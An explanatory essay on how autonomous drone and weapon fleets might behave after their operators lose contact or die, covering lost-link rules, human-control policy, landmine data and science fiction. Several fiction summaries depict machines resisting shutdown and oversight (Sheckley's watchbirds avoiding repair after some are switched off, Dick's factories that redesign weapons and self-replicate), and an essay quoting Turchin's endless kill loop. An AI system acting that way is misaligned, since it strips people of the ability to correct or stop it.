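# Robot and drone fleets after human control collapses: what autonomous machines would do when their operators are gone

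## What it means for machines to lose their operators

Armies, coastguards, quarries and farms use machines that fly, drive, sail or stand guard with little manual steering. Each machine has an operator, the person or organisation that gives it orders and can change or cancel them, usually by radio. A fleet is many machines under one command. Fiction since the 1950s has given four main answers to the question of what a fleet would do if its operators lost contact with it, scattered or died. Engineers and military lawyers deal with a small version of the same question whenever a drone stops receiving signals.

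The loss of the operators can mean any of three quite different events, and a machine has very few ways to tell them apart. Stories and papers about risk often treat them as one.

### A broken link, a broken command, dead operators

In the mildest case, the operators are alive and at their posts, but the radio link fails because a hill blocks the signal, an enemy jams the frequency or an antenna snaps. Aviators call this "lost link", meaning that the machine no longer receives signals from its operator. PilotsCafe's *Lost Link (LL)* describes the link's two parts, citing the glossary of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. An uplink carries commands to the aircraft, and a downlink carries its status back to the pilot. Either can fail alone, so a pilot may be able to monitor a drone but not steer it, or steer it without seeing its status. Unmanned aircraft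 rely heavily on this link because they have no pilot on board (FAA, 2013), so regulators and manufacturers plan for its failure.

In the second case, the command structure breaks up. People survive, and some may be within sight of the machines with working radios, but they lack either the authority or the codes to give orders. The officer who could have sent a recall (a command that ends a mission already under way) may be dead, her ministry may have dissolved, or the key for signing messages may have burned with the headquarters.

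In the third case, the operators are dead and nobody replaces them. Commands stop, and so does all the other work people did for the fleet, even small jobs like scraping ice off a wing.

A machine cannot reliably distinguish these three cases with its own instruments. It can measure the time since the last valid message and the noise on the channel, and it can test itself for faulty parts. Heavy noise suggests jamming, and either jamming or a faulty part points to a broken link. But a quiet channel and a healthy receiver are equally consistent with all three cases, and no sensor can detect whether a chain of command still exists.

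Survivors without codes do put something on the air. It arrives as messages that fail verification, and sound software discards them. A colonel who has lost the key and an enemy impostor transmit the same thing, a message without a valid signature, and designers work hard to keep the impostor out. Under the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), they must fit anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity in proportion to the harm that unauthorised parties could do. The same protection shuts out the colonel. (It can also fail the other way: a deserter who walks off with a valid key is, as far as the receiver goes, the operator.)

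A machine can measure how long it has been without a signal, but it cannot determine from the silence alone whether its operators are dead or the signal is being jammed. The signal may not even stop as soon as the operators die, since a ground station on a backup generator could keep transmitting routine status checks. The FAA's definition of lost link, as PilotsCafe gives it, does not distinguish between causes, and it also covers any case in which "the pilot is unable to effect control of the aircraft".

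For the first hour, the machine behaves the same way in all three cases. Over a year, the cases diverge because people can intervene differently in each. Operators with a broken link repair it and recall the machine, while their technicians maintain its base. If the chain of command has broken, survivors may rebuild some authority, find the codes, or walk up to the machine with tools. If the operators are dead and have no successors, any change has to come from wear, strangers or the machines themselves.

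### How people command a fleet

How much a fleet loses along with its operators depends on how much they were doing, and in particular on whether they chose the targets. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects a target and applies force to it without human intervention. Once a person switches it on, its sensors measure such things as heat, shape, speed, weight or sound, and a match with a stored "target profile" triggers the strike. *Target profiles* (2020), by the weapons policy organisation Article 36, defines the profile as the set of conditions under which the system will apply force. The ICRC says the user does not choose "or even know" the specific target, or the precise time or place of the strike.

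Under this definition, a landmine is an autonomous weapon, even though it has no artificial intelligence and its whole target profile is weight or movement. A drone that finds its own way to a target picked by a person is not. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, clarify this distinction by dividing a weapon into four functions, each of which may be autonomous or not: mobility, navigation, targeting and triggering. A precision-guided munition moves and triggers by itself, but a person does the targeting. Samsung's sentry gun stays at a fixed post and picks out targets with motion detectors, but a human controls the trigger.

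Armed forces use roughly three degrees of control over such machines. At the tightest, a human approves each act. The U.S. Department of Defense calls a weapon of this kind semi-autonomous. It may search for, track and rank targets, but it engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A specific group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a certain model. At the middle degree, the weapon selects and attacks targets itself while a person watches and can stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable. At the loosest, a crew assigns the machine a category of target and sends it out with no communications link. U.S. policy does not require the tightest degree, often called having a "human in the loop" because a person must act before the weapon does. Horowitz (2025) corrects the common belief that it does in *Autonomous Weapon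 Systems*.

The effect of losing contact with operators depends on the degree of human control. If a human must approve each attack, the machine starts no new ones, though a missile already on its way to a chosen target will finish its flight. If a human can only veto attacks, they continue unless designers have added a rule for lost contact. A machine sent out with no communication link is unaffected when its operators die, because it was already operating without contact.

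Official policy only partly settles what happens when a machine loses its supervisor. The 2012 edition of the U.S. Department of Defense's directive explicitly said that if communications were lost, a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform must not select targets that an authorised human had not already selected. The policy section of the 2023 edition lacks that sentence. It requires more broadly that a weapon break off or obtain fresh input from an operator if it cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commanders intended. Read literally, this requirement does not apply to a weapon that has lost its link but stays within those limits. The wording may have changed since, because a presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the policy, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*.

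Most autonomous weapons now in service sit at the middle degree. The ICRC reports that a human supervises almost all of them in real time and can intervene, that many are stationary, and that militaries typically use them against missiles, radars and warships. Mines are the large exception. Human control may be loosening, however. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes a revised American doctrine that envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would shift work from the tightest degree to the middle one. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human always remains in the loop for critical decisions.

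Systems described as supervised can also get little supervision. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for the US Congress. Three of ten officials building military AI projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. The ten were drawn from more than 300 projects, some at an early stage and not all of them weapons, so the result is at most weak evidence about military AI in general. Public information also does not always establish how far humans took part in a given attack, according to Anews.

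Firlej and Taeihagh also distinguish direct from indirect control, a distinction that bears more closely on abandoned machines. Direct control means the machine depends on a person during use, such as an operator who can override it. Indirect control works through design and testing, and rests on how far people can trust the machine to perform as they intended. When the operators disappear, only indirect control remains, and whether it counts as control is disputed. American officials prefer to speak of human "judgment", which they say automation can implement. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the new directive deletes several references to "control" and never explains what an appropriate level of judgment is. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* takes the stricter position that human input in earlier phases cannot substitute for control in use. This seems right as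 a rule for fighting a war, but an abandoned fleet has only that earlier input, and the last human choices that affect it may be ones a software team made years before.

A swarm is a fleet whose members coordinate directly with one another. The ICRC counts the development of swarm technology among the trends that risk eroding existing legal limits. When a swarm loses its operators, its members still exchange signals, so a drone can be in radio contact with others while no person commands it. If the operators are alive, a drone with a clear view of the base can relay their recall order to another behind a hill. It can also relay a target that is out of date.

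### One patrol drone

In a hypothetical case, an army that expects an armoured attack across a river keeps a drone flying over forty kilometres of the river's banks. The drone is one of a fleet of twelve, carries two small missiles, and lands by itself on a charging pad beside a barracks. One morning in August, the barracks stops transmitting.

When a machine loses its operators, its orders remain in memory. A drone might have orders to fly along the river at dawn and dusk, return to the pad at one quarter charge, and attack whatever fits the target description on the east bank. These are standing orders, which stay in force until someone with authority cancels them, and with the operators gone, no one can. Engineers sometimes want a machine to keep following its instructions in this way. The *Voyager 30 Year Plan*, a mission plan for NASA's two Voyager space probes, provides for a stored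 sequence of instructions to keep a spacecraft operating if it can no longer receive commands.

The drone also has a map, loaded in April, that shows the river, the limits of the patrol and a no-fire circle around a hospital. The map doesn't include a camp of displaced families that went up in June.

The weapon's target description is a moving object on tracks, longer than six metres, with a hot engine. This fits a tank, but it also fits a tracked combine harvester, a common enough sight beside a river in August. The description doesn't include whether the war is still going on, because no sensor measures that. The law of war makes people responsible for judging whether strikes are lawful. In the ICRC's view, commanders must do this in advance for every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and for as long as it is active, allowing for changes they can reasonably foresee. An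 officer planning a two-week patrol in April could have made that assessment for the patrol, but nobody has made one that covers August.

The machine's battery lasts four hours and recharges from a pad on the ground. The pad runs on mains power or, if that fails, on a diesel generator with fuel for three days.

The last factor is the rule for silence, the behaviour that the makers or the army programmed for a lost link. A drone might be programmed to circle after ten minutes without a valid message, then land on its pad and shut down after thirty. But the army had a reason to let the patrol continue instead, because an enemy about to cross the river would begin by jamming the radio. Both rules are sensible responses to a broken link, and programmers could have written either without considering that the operators might be dead.

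Suppose the army set the drone to continue, and the harvester comes down to the east bank on the third evening, while the generator is still running. If an operator has to approve each shot, the drone transmits a picture, gets no reply and does not fire. If an operator can only veto a shot, the drone fires after thirty seconds without an objection. If the drone is set up to fly without a link, it fires without waiting. A day or so later the generator runs out of fuel, and the drone sits on its pad with a flat battery in all three cases.

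### The four answers and where they part

- The machines carry on, patrolling and attacking under their last orders because nobody is left to cancel them.
- They adapt and multiply: they repair themselves, alter their behaviour and build new machines from raw or salvaged material.
- They keep serving, and go on cooking, cleaning or standing guard for people who no longer exist.
- They stop, because fuel, spare parts or a built-in rule runs out on them before long.

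The patrol drone could carry on or stop, depending on facts its army fixed in advance, such as the rule for what it does when it stops receiving signals. Anyone who expects machines to carry on has to assume that designers chose continuation or never considered the matter, while anyone who expects them to stop can argue that designers chose stopping.

A machine with a rule to continue without its operators can still run out of power or supplies. Solar panels on the drone's wings would remove the need for the generator, but the drone would still have only two missiles and nobody to load more. Machines that serve an empty house need power and supplies for years. Machines that build copies of themselves also need mines, factories and transport that run without people.

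How a fleet recognizes targets affects how much harm it does while it still runs, but has little effect on how long it lasts. For a drone programmed to attack tanks, the harm depends on how many harvesters, buses and ambulances also fit its description of a tank. A fleet that adapts poses a further problem, because its target description might change after the last person who understood it is gone.

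The means of switching the machines off matter most where the command has broken up but people have survived. The survivors' ability to stop the machines may depend on having a code or being able to reach the charging pad with bolt cutters. The ICRC wants a treaty to require timely deactivation by a human or, where necessary, self-destruction or self-neutralisation, the last two of which would work even if no one survived.

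Twelve drones on one river are a danger to one district, while a hundred thousand across a continent could endanger a country's recovery if they kept flying. But the larger fleet would also need a hundred thousand working batteries and enough chargers for them, with no one to repair either.

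## The view that machines carry on with their last orders

The patrol drone that fires on a harvester is following an instruction that made sense in April, and everyone who could cancel it is gone. Most stories about abandoned weapons start from this idea. More real deaths fit this view than any of the other three answers, because a landmine works in much the same way.

### Why an order outlasts the people who gave it

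A standing order stays in force by default. Recalling a machine requires a living officer, a valid code and a working receiver. If any of these is missing, the machine keeps following its last order unless its designers programmed it to stop when messages stop arriving.

The machine needs very little intelligence. Alexey Turchin, in *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, a paper on whether drone armies could cause a global catastrophe, writes out a program for such an army in three lines: find a human, kill the human, repeat. His point is that a hostile program could turn an existing robot army on everyone without being superintelligent. For an abandoned fleet, the important line is the third, because it has no end condition. The cure can be just as short, and Turchin mentions an instruction to turn off after ten hours. (The first line is much harder to build than it looks. A landmine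 avoids the difficulty by waiting for the human to come to it.)

Fleet size also supports this view. If a hundred thousand armed drones lost their operators and 99% landed and switched off as designed, a thousand would still be flying, and those are the ones survivors would meet. But machines in one fleet usually run the same software, so either all of them have a stop rule or none do. If they have one, the drones still flying would mostly be damaged, with a stuck clock or corrupted memory, and there is no good reason to put their number at one in a hundred rather than one in ten thousand.

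### Stories in which nobody is left to cancel the order

Philip K. Dick's *The Gun* (1952) is the barest version of the idea. A survey ship from another solar system comes to investigate a planet where its people saw an atomic explosion. The surface is fused slag with nothing alive on it, but two well-aimed shells hit the ship and force it down. Three of the crew walk to a ruined city and find an enormous gun on a swivel base. When one of them, Dorle, throws a rock in the air, the barrel moves at once to follow it. He tells the others, who have been looking for a gunner, that the gun fires itself.

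The gun's order is to shoot anything that flies, and nobody has cancelled it because the whole population is dead. The victims are strangers who had no part in the war. Their captain dies after the crash, and the rest cannot take off without being shot at again.

Under the gun, the crew find a vault of films, pictures and records, which the dead civilisation had hoped to come back for. Dorle remarks that the gun will keep the treasure safe until it rots. Another officer, Nasha, realises that the gun covers only the sky and that anyone on the ground could disable it with a crowbar. The crew wreck the gun and leave, intending to return. After they go, automatic machines start to repair and reload it.

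Earlier in the story, Dorle predicts that the gun will "go on until it wears out", which is a fair statement of simple persistence and puts a limit on the danger. Dick removes that limit in the last lines. As the website Philip K. Dick Fans puts it, automatic guns have automatic maintenance. But a gun with its own repair crew needs spare parts, fresh shells and something to make them, and a story that includes all this has moved some way towards the view that machines repair themselves and multiply.

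A couple of decades after Dick wrote, the US Navy had a gun that could fire itself. The Phalanx, in service since 1977, searches for incoming missiles and aircraft, tracks them, shoots, checks whether it has hit them and determines when to cease fire. Daniel H. Wilson, in *Retro Robots on the Battlefield*, says it does the job "start to finish" because it has to act faster than people can react. It is mounted on a ship, though, and depends on sailors to keep the ship running.

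In the video game *NieR: Automata* (2017), directed by Yoko Taro, two robot armies keep fighting after their operators have died. Aliens invaded Earth with an army of machines ordered to defeat the enemy. An army of androids fights them under orders to win the planet back for humanity, which the androids believe is sheltering on the Moon. The player eventually learns that humans died out long ago and that the machines killed the aliens who built them.

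The two orders survive for different reasons. The androids' order is still being issued because the androids behind their military programme forged a human council on the Moon to keep up morale. Even sound software that checks a message's sender would not help here, since the forgers run the channel. The machine network avoids winning because it has worked out that victory would leave it without an enemy and therefore without a purpose. Its order to defeat an enemy therefore continues, although such an order, unlike one to patrol, should have a natural end. No humans are left, but the androids and machines suffer for thousands of years. *NieR: Automata* is weak support for the claim that persistence takes little intelligence, because a network that can reason about its own purpose is far more sophisticated than Turchin's three lines.

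### Stories in which someone is still alive

In Walter M. Miller's "Dumb Waiter" (1952), people have survived a war but lost control of the city that helped to fight it. Worlds Without End's *Reviewing Miller, Part 3* outlines the plot. A computer called Central, built to run the city's mechanised systems, still controls traffic, sends out energy bills and enforces the law. Robot police arrest jaywalkers and anyone else who breaks long-forgotten rules. Prisoners starve in crumbling jails, where machines hand them empty trays. Rusting bombers still fly bombing missions every day, although they have no bombs left.

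Several orders, all ordinary, remain in force here because the people who gave them are dead or scattered and most of the survivors, who live in the countryside, would rather destroy the machines than try to command them. One man, Mitch, heads into the city with other plans, and the people who suffer are those who go back.

Miller is unusually careful about supplies. His bombers are harmless because they have used up their bombs, though the city must still provide them with fuel and engine repairs. The jail still kills because it needs only a locked door. If the same holds outside fiction, the longest-lasting danger in an abandoned system may come from its simplest parts and depend little on how heavily it was armed.

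Miller's "I Made You" (1954), set on the Moon, is about a broken war machine whose operators are alive. Miller tells it from the point of view of the machine, Grumbler, which perceives the world by radio and seismometer. According to Schlock Value's review, *I Made You* (2018), Grumbler has several faults, the worst of them in its friend-or-foe identification, the signals by which a weapon recognises those it must not attack. It now treats everything in its territory as an enemy. A repair team arrives without knowing this, and Grumbler attacks them on sight. One man, Sawyer, escapes into a cave, where his oxygen is running out.

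Grumbler's order is to defend its ground, as its makers intended. Sawyer is on the same side and close enough to communicate with the machine, but the fault that makes it dangerous also prevents it from being corrected. The story takes its title from his plea that he made the machine, which fails to stop it. Of all the reasons in these stories for an order to go uncancelled, this seems the most plausible, since it requires no war or extinction, only one broken component in a machine that was already armed. It also endangers technicians first, because they are the people most likely to approach a faulty weapon.

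In Keith Laumer's "The Last Command" (1967), by contrast, a recall succeeds. Soldiers have buried a huge robot tank, radioactive from its last battle and apparently dead. Decades later, builders blasting nearby reactivate it. The tank mistakes the explosions for an enemy attack, digs itself out and heads for a city, and modern weapons cannot stop it. It is still following its order to keep fighting, which nobody cancelled after the war because people assumed the tank no longer worked. An old veteran who once served with the tank walks out to meet it, and it recognises him and obeys. He leads it away from the city, but the hull is still so radioactive that going near it will kill him.

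The threat ends because a man whose voice the tank accepts as a valid code is still alive. Had he died a few years earlier, no one in the city could have cancelled the tank's order. Laumer's story therefore supports a narrower claim than Dick's, that an uncancelled order is dangerous when the machine outlives the people whose commands it accepts. Armies that keep their codes in a safe, with successors who know where to find them, would be in a better position than this city.

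In "Metalhead" (2017), an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* written by Charlie Brooker, three people break into a warehouse to fetch a box of teddy bears for a dying child. A four-legged robot, which the characters call a dog, kills two of them and hunts the third, Bella, across the moors. It appears to have orders to guard the warehouse and pursue intruders. The episode never explains who gave the orders, whether that person is alive or what happened to everybody else.

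From up a tree, Bella throws sweets at the robot, each of which makes it stir, until its battery runs down, but it starts again the next day. She eventually disables it, but it has driven tracking devices into her body, and more dogs are on the way. "Metalhead" leaves the robot's owners out of the story, which makes it a good picture of how survivors would know what such a machine does but not why. It is a weak argument for the view that machines carry on with their last orders, because anything could be controlling the dogs, including a living operator.

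These stories suggest reasons an order might go uncancelled, from extinction to a single faulty part, but they are not evidence about real machines. The evidence that weapons go on hurting people after their owners have left comes from much cruder devices.

### Landmines

A landmine has about the shortest order a weapon can have: explode when something presses here. A soldier gives the order by laying and arming the mine. Most mines have no receiver, so nobody can recall them by radio. Except for types with a timer, which the law requires in some cases, they remain dangerous until somebody steps on them or digs them up. Wilson does not count mines as robots, even if they are autonomous weapons, because he defines a robot as something that senses, decides and acts, and a simple trigger is too little to call a decision.

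The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' annual *Landmine Monitor* recorded at least 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives in 2025, according to the Mines Advisory Group's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026). This was 10 per cent more than in 2024 and the highest total since 2020. The Insider's *Число жертв мин достигло максимума в мире за пять лет* (2026) breaks the total down into 1,955 deaths, 4,930 injuries and 44 people whose fate is unknown. Civilians made up 84 per cent of the victims whose status was known. Half of the civilians whose age was known were children, according to Arab News' *Children made up half of civilian mine casualties in 2025, report says* (2026). Common Dreams quotes the previous edition's total of 165,724 recorded casualties since the Mine Ban Treaty took effect in 1999.

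These figures are an imperfect measure of the harm done by abandoned weapons. They include casualties from unexploded bombs and shells, which, unlike mines, were meant to explode on impact and kill later by accident. Improvised mines set off by their victims were the largest category in 2025, with 1,530 casualties, or 22 per cent of the total. Many of the weapons are also new. Myanmar had the most casualties of any country, 1,891, and both its army and the militias fighting it lay mines in a continuing civil war, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) also lists new use among the causes of the toll. Mines laid by a militia that is still active provide little evidence of what happens once the militia has gone. But the count also misses unreported victims, and the campaign's experts concede that the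 true number is probably higher.

Syria is a much closer parallel to a fleet that has lost its command. Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and one of the armies that had fought the war lost its chain of command. In 2025 the country recorded 1,602 casualties, over 50 per cent more than the year before. Yeshua Moser-Puangsuwan, a co-author of the *Landmine Monitor*, called this "a post-war crisis" and told reporters that the main cause was people going home. Farmers were especially at risk as they began to work their land again. The weapons had not changed, but more people were now exposed to them. Like Miller's city, an empty village with mined fields hurts nobody until people return, so after a general collapse one would expect few casualties in the worst places at first, and more as survivors tried to resettle.

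The age of a minefield depends on when the fighting stopped. Syria's war began in 2011, so its mines are at most about fifteen years old. The explosives left in Southeast Asia are much older. The Los Angeles Times names Cambodia, Laos and Vietnam among the places where contamination is widespread. The wars in Vietnam and Laos ended in 1975 and Cambodia's in the late 1990s, so the explosives there are between 25 and 50 years old, or older. In Laos, most of them are unexploded American bombs, not mines. Süddeutsche Zeitung's *So viele Opfer durch Landminen wie seit 2020 nicht mehr* (2026) reports that countless mines stay live for decades after a conflict ends, which is why so many victims are civilians.

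People can remove mines, but only slowly. At least 65 states and other areas have known or suspected contamination, and teams cleared less land in 2025 than in 2024. Meanwhile, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have left the Mine Ban Treaty, citing the threat from Russia. Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million antipersonnel mines, and Finland plans to start producing a million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Clearance also depends on donors, trained teams and working hospitals. A society that had lost its government would have fewer of all three, so old minefields would last longer than they do now.

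### Japan's balloon bombs

The second precedent is much smaller, and its operators were alive throughout. From November 1944, the Japanese army released about 9,300 hydrogen balloons carrying incendiary and explosive bombs into the strong high-altitude winds that blow across the Pacific towards North America. The launch crews could not call them back. Whenever a balloon sank too low, a pressure-operated mechanism dropped sandbags to make it rise, and once the sandbags were gone, it released the bombs. A small charge was then supposed to destroy the balloon.

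The Japanese army stopped launching balloon bombs in April 1945. On 5 May, a church group on an outing near Bly, Oregon, found one in the forest. A bomb exploded, killing Elsie Mitchell, who was pregnant, and five children. American investigators concluded that the balloon had been there for about a month. The US government had asked newspapers not to report the balloons, so that Japan would not learn that any had arrived, and the group did not know what it had found. Forestry workers found another balloon in British Columbia in October 2014, and a navy team blew it up.

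The balloons fit the persistence view only in part. They were not autonomous weapons in the Red Cross sense, since they had no target profile and dropped their bombs on whatever lay below. The war was also still going on when the six people died. Japan's commanders had given up on the campaign, perhaps because they had little sign that it was working, but their decision only stopped future launches and had no effect on balloons already in the air or on the ground. Any weapon that cannot receive a recall has this problem, even when its commanders are still in place.

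About 9,300 balloon launches led to only six deaths, all in one place, because the balloons could not search for people and most of the land beneath them was empty. Long after release, the danger came from somebody finding one. Whether an abandoned drone would do more harm depends largely on whether it can still search for targets.

### Where the mine analogy breaks down

Turchin compares stray drones with landmines, which go on harming civilians for years and decades after a war. He thinks drones could be worse because, unlike mines, they can move and seek out new targets. He estimates that civilians make up about half of the victims in present wars, and most of them live within a few miles of the fighting because stray bullets and shells travel no further. An autonomous drone that had lost its target could cover far more ground, or wait far longer, before it struck.

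A mine stays where it is, so anyone who knows where a minefield is can avoid it. People in mined countries put up signs and teach children which paths to use. Signs would not work against a drone that moves around and recharges itself from sunlight. Turchin supposes that such a machine might travel 10 kilometres a day. At that rate, everyone in an area of about 300 square kilometres would be within its reach on the first day. He adds that drones lost on a battlefield could roam the Earth for a long time.

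A mine lasts because it has few parts that can wear out. A simple one consists of a case, a fuse and some explosive, and it can sit inactive for thirty years before it explodes. The parts that would let it hunt, such as a motor, a battery, a camera and a processor, can all break. Turchin partly concedes this in another passage, where he observes that a phone can run for years if someone keeps charging it, but that it has none of the mechanical parts a drone needs, which may be more fragile. He doesn't estimate how long those parts would last, so his claim that drones could roam for a long time rests on their power supply and ignores wear on parts such as propellers. How long drones could keep operating depends largely on both wear and energy, and each needs its own evidence.

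Some weapons fall between the two. The US Navy's CAPTOR, in common use by 1979, is a sea mine that lies in deep water and identifies submarines by their sound. When one comes within range, it releases a homing torpedo, which circles until it finds the target. Wilson quotes a description of it as a "mousetrap that chases the mouse". The CAPTOR lies still nearly all the time, which saves energy and wear, and moves only once. Even so, it can wait only months, while a plain landmine can wait decades. Turchin's list of possible drones includes a similar machine for land, a "jumping landmine" that would protect an area by flying around it. A fleet built like this could stay dangerous for much longer than one that patrols all day, so it deserves more attention than the roaming hunters of fiction.

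A rough calculation shows how mobility and endurance trade off. Suppose the patrol drone on the river watches a strip one kilometre wide along its 40 kilometres of bank, and keeps going for four days until its generator runs out of fuel and its battery is flat. It threatens 40 square kilometres over that time, or 160 square-kilometre-days. A mine that threatens one square metre for thirty years totals about 0.011 square-kilometre-days, so by this measure the drone is nearly 15,000 times as dangerous.

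However, the measure leaves out ammunition. A mine is a single charge and the drone carries two missiles, so the drone can strike at most twice. Mobility makes each missile more likely to hit someone but doesn't add missiles. The fleet's twelve drones can make 24 attacks in total. An army that lays a million mines leaves behind a million possible explosions. The *Landmine Monitor* records the explosions that occur, but most of the mines will never explode.

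Drones now also lay mines. The *Landmine Monitor* reports that Ukraine has used antipersonnel mines dropped by drones, in breach of its treaty obligations. These mines stay armed after the drone's crew is dead and its battery is flat. If such a fleet lost its operators, the drones might be on the ground within a week, but survivors would still have to find out where the mines were.

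## The view that machines adapt, repair themselves and multiply

Drones that run down within a week would work again if other machines repaired them, as happens to the weapon in Dick's "The Gun". A fleet with its own workshops could keep operating after its first set of spare parts ran out, and one that could also build new machines could continue after all its original machines had failed.

On this view, a fleet able to learn and reproduce would not just last but drift away from what its makers wanted. While operators are present, they scrap the machines that do the job badly and order more of those that do it well. Once the operators are gone, the most common machines would be those that last and get copied, whether or not they do the job well. A drone that never found a tank but reliably recharged in sunlight would leave more copies than one that was good at finding tanks but ran out of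 power.

### Learning, redesign and selection

Stories about adapting machines usually run three processes together, although they work at different speeds and need different things.

Learning happens within one machine during its working life. The patrol drone on the river might adjust its target description after each flight, so that it ignored a burnt-out tank it had already hit. Its body would stay the same, and what it had learned would be lost when it broke, unless it had sent the update to the other eleven drones.

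Redesign takes place in a factory, where a person or a program studies reports from the field, alters the drawings and builds a different model, perhaps with longer wings. This allows large changes from one model to the next, but it requires something that can design and a score for comparing drones.

Selection requires neither a designer nor clever machines. When machines copy themselves, a few copies come out slightly different, and those that last longer leave more copies of their own. Only selection can produce drift in the strong sense, where nobody's purpose steers the result, but most of the famous stories are about learning or redesign.

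### A definition of murder that keeps growing

In Robert Sheckley's story *Watchbird* (1953), seven companies build flying machines for the US government. The machines detect the brain waves and gland secretions of a person about to commit murder, and stun him before he can act. Some killers give off no such signs, and the birds would stop only about 70 per cent of murders without learning circuits. The makers therefore add these circuits, so that each bird looks for new signs of murder and radios what it finds to all the others.

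At first violent crime falls by half, then by half again. But the makers have defined murder as one living organism using violence to stop the functions of another, and the birds apply this definition more and more broadly. They stun a slaughterhouse worker, the warden at an execution and a farmer about to whip his horse. A patient dies because a bird will not let the surgeon operate. When one company switches off some of its birds, the rest conclude that they are living organisms too, and stop coming in for weekly repairs. By the end they are defending flies, parked cars and the soil. Nobody can plough or harvest, and famine has begun.

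Much of the story involves no change in the machines. The written definition of murder covers any organism, not only people, so the slaughterhouse worker counted as a murderer from the first day. Macintyre, the chief engineer at one of the companies, admits that he and his colleagues should have qualified the conditions. This part of the story belongs with the cases of machines that carry on under a badly worded order. Only the later steps, in which the birds extend "living organism" to cars and to the Earth itself, depend on learning.

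Sheckley's operators are alive throughout, with a functioning government and working factories. They lose control because the birds have no central command and could be turned off only when they came in for repairs. The birds cannot reproduce, and Macintyre estimates that without repairs they will run down in six months to a year. Gelsen, who owns his company, proposes to wait, but the government orders a fleet of armoured Hawks to hunt them, with faster learning circuits and no restrictions. In the last lines, a Hawk discovers that there are other kinds of living things to kill. Frightened people therefore build the second and worse generation of machines. Had the operators all been dead, there would have been no Hawks, and the watchbirds would have been scrap within about a year, although nobody could have farmed during that time.

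A fleet could appear to have adapted even if it had learned nothing. Survivors might well think machines had learned to disobey if the only drones they met were the few damaged ones that had failed to land. But those drones build no copies of themselves and wear out like any others.

### Factories that design their own weapons

In *Second Variety* (Dick, 1953), the factories redesign the machines, rather than the machines changing themselves. The United Nations side is losing a war with the Soviet Union when it introduces "claws", bladed metal spheres that find people by their warmth. Automatic factories deep underground build the claws, and people keep well away. UN soldiers wear a tab whose radiation disables any claw that comes near. Technicians on the Moon improve the designs at first, but later the factories invent new types on their own, and these look human. One looks like a wounded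 soldier on a crutch and another like a small boy with a teddy bear. Each asks for shelter in a bunker and, once inside, lets in the others.

Major Hendricks, on his way to peace talks, finds three survivors at the Russian lines. Two of them turn out to be machines of different varieties. One, Tasso, gets him to give her his rocket and the signal for reaching the Moon base. As more Tassos close in on him, he realises that a factory had designed the bomb she used against other claws for that purpose.

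Hendricks wonders whether the claws are a new species produced by evolution. Rudi, the one human among the three survivors, replies that they are only machines with a job. Most of the plot supports Rudi. The army has used claws for less than a year, and in that time they have gone from spheres with blades to a machine that passes for a woman, asks for cigarettes and discusses rocket piloting. Blind trial and error among copies could hardly have produced that change so quickly. Something is designing them, and nearly every new feature makes it easier to get into a bunker and kill people, which is what the makers asked for.

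Redesign could also explain why the tabs fail. The new varieties have a lead lining that blocks the tabs' radiation, so they kill UN soldiers as readily as Russians. Dick does not explain how the factories choose between designs, but a factory that scored them by kills alone would rate a design lower for sparing its own side. The factories could have produced the new varieties without any change of purpose if the people who built them had left their own safety out of the score.

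Tasso's bomb is harder to explain, since destroying other claws doesn't help kill people. Philip K. Dick Fans describes the claws as machines that "evolve to one purpose only", the destruction of mankind, but the ending contradicts this. The most likely explanation comes from Tasso's remark that each variety is made in a different factory and that the varieties communicate little. Factories with no common command could come to treat one another's products as obstacles. If they also built new factories, those with better bombs would leave more new factories behind, and selection could begin. But the story never shows a factory building another factory.

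Dick's *Autofac* (1955) describes automatic factories, set up during a world war, that still supply the survivors with food, clothes and razor blades and use most of the remaining ore to do it. The survivors want to run industry themselves, but the war has destroyed the knowledge of how to give the factories orders. The factories will shut down once people are producing the same goods independently, but people can't do that while the factories control the equipment and use up the materials.

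A settler named O'Neill gets a factory's attention by complaining that its milk is "pizzled", a word he has made up. The factory sends a talking machine to investigate, but he cannot persuade it to agree to a shutdown. The settlers then pile up tungsten between two factories that are both short of it, and the factories go to war, with others joining as allies. A little over a year later, the Kansas City factory is in ruins and the settlements, without supplies, are close to ruin too. Deep under the wreck, a sealed workshop is still firing out capsules of microscopic machinery. Where one has landed, the machinery is building a miniature copy of the factory.

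According to Philip K. Dick Fans, Dick wrote in 1976 that fully automated factories might begin to show "the instinct for survival" found in living things. The plot works without such an instinct, because a factory ordered to keep supplying goods must preserve itself to do so. The factories redesign their weapons, and by the end their bombs are better than those people had used in their own war, but their purpose doesn't change. They fight because inflexible directives require them to collect raw material, and the new factory is a replica of the old.

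The capsules in *Autofac* would evolve only if they differed in ways their copies could inherit. They copy a factory, and some will survive better than others because some will land on ore and some in a lake. But where a capsule lands is a matter of luck and isn't passed on to its copies. Without heritable differences, later factories will be no better at surviving than the first.

### Fleets that multiply without changing

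Fred Saberhagen's Berserker stories, which began in 1963 with "Without a Thought", also feature machines that multiply without drifting from their original design. Berserkers are enormous automatic warships that travel the galaxy destroying all life. A long-extinct race built them for a war against another race, which is now also extinct. They repair themselves and, in the wider series, build more of their kind. Saberhagen makes a berserker's tactics unpredictable by linking them to the random decay of radioactive atoms. This varies how the machine fights but produces no changes that the machines it builds could inherit.

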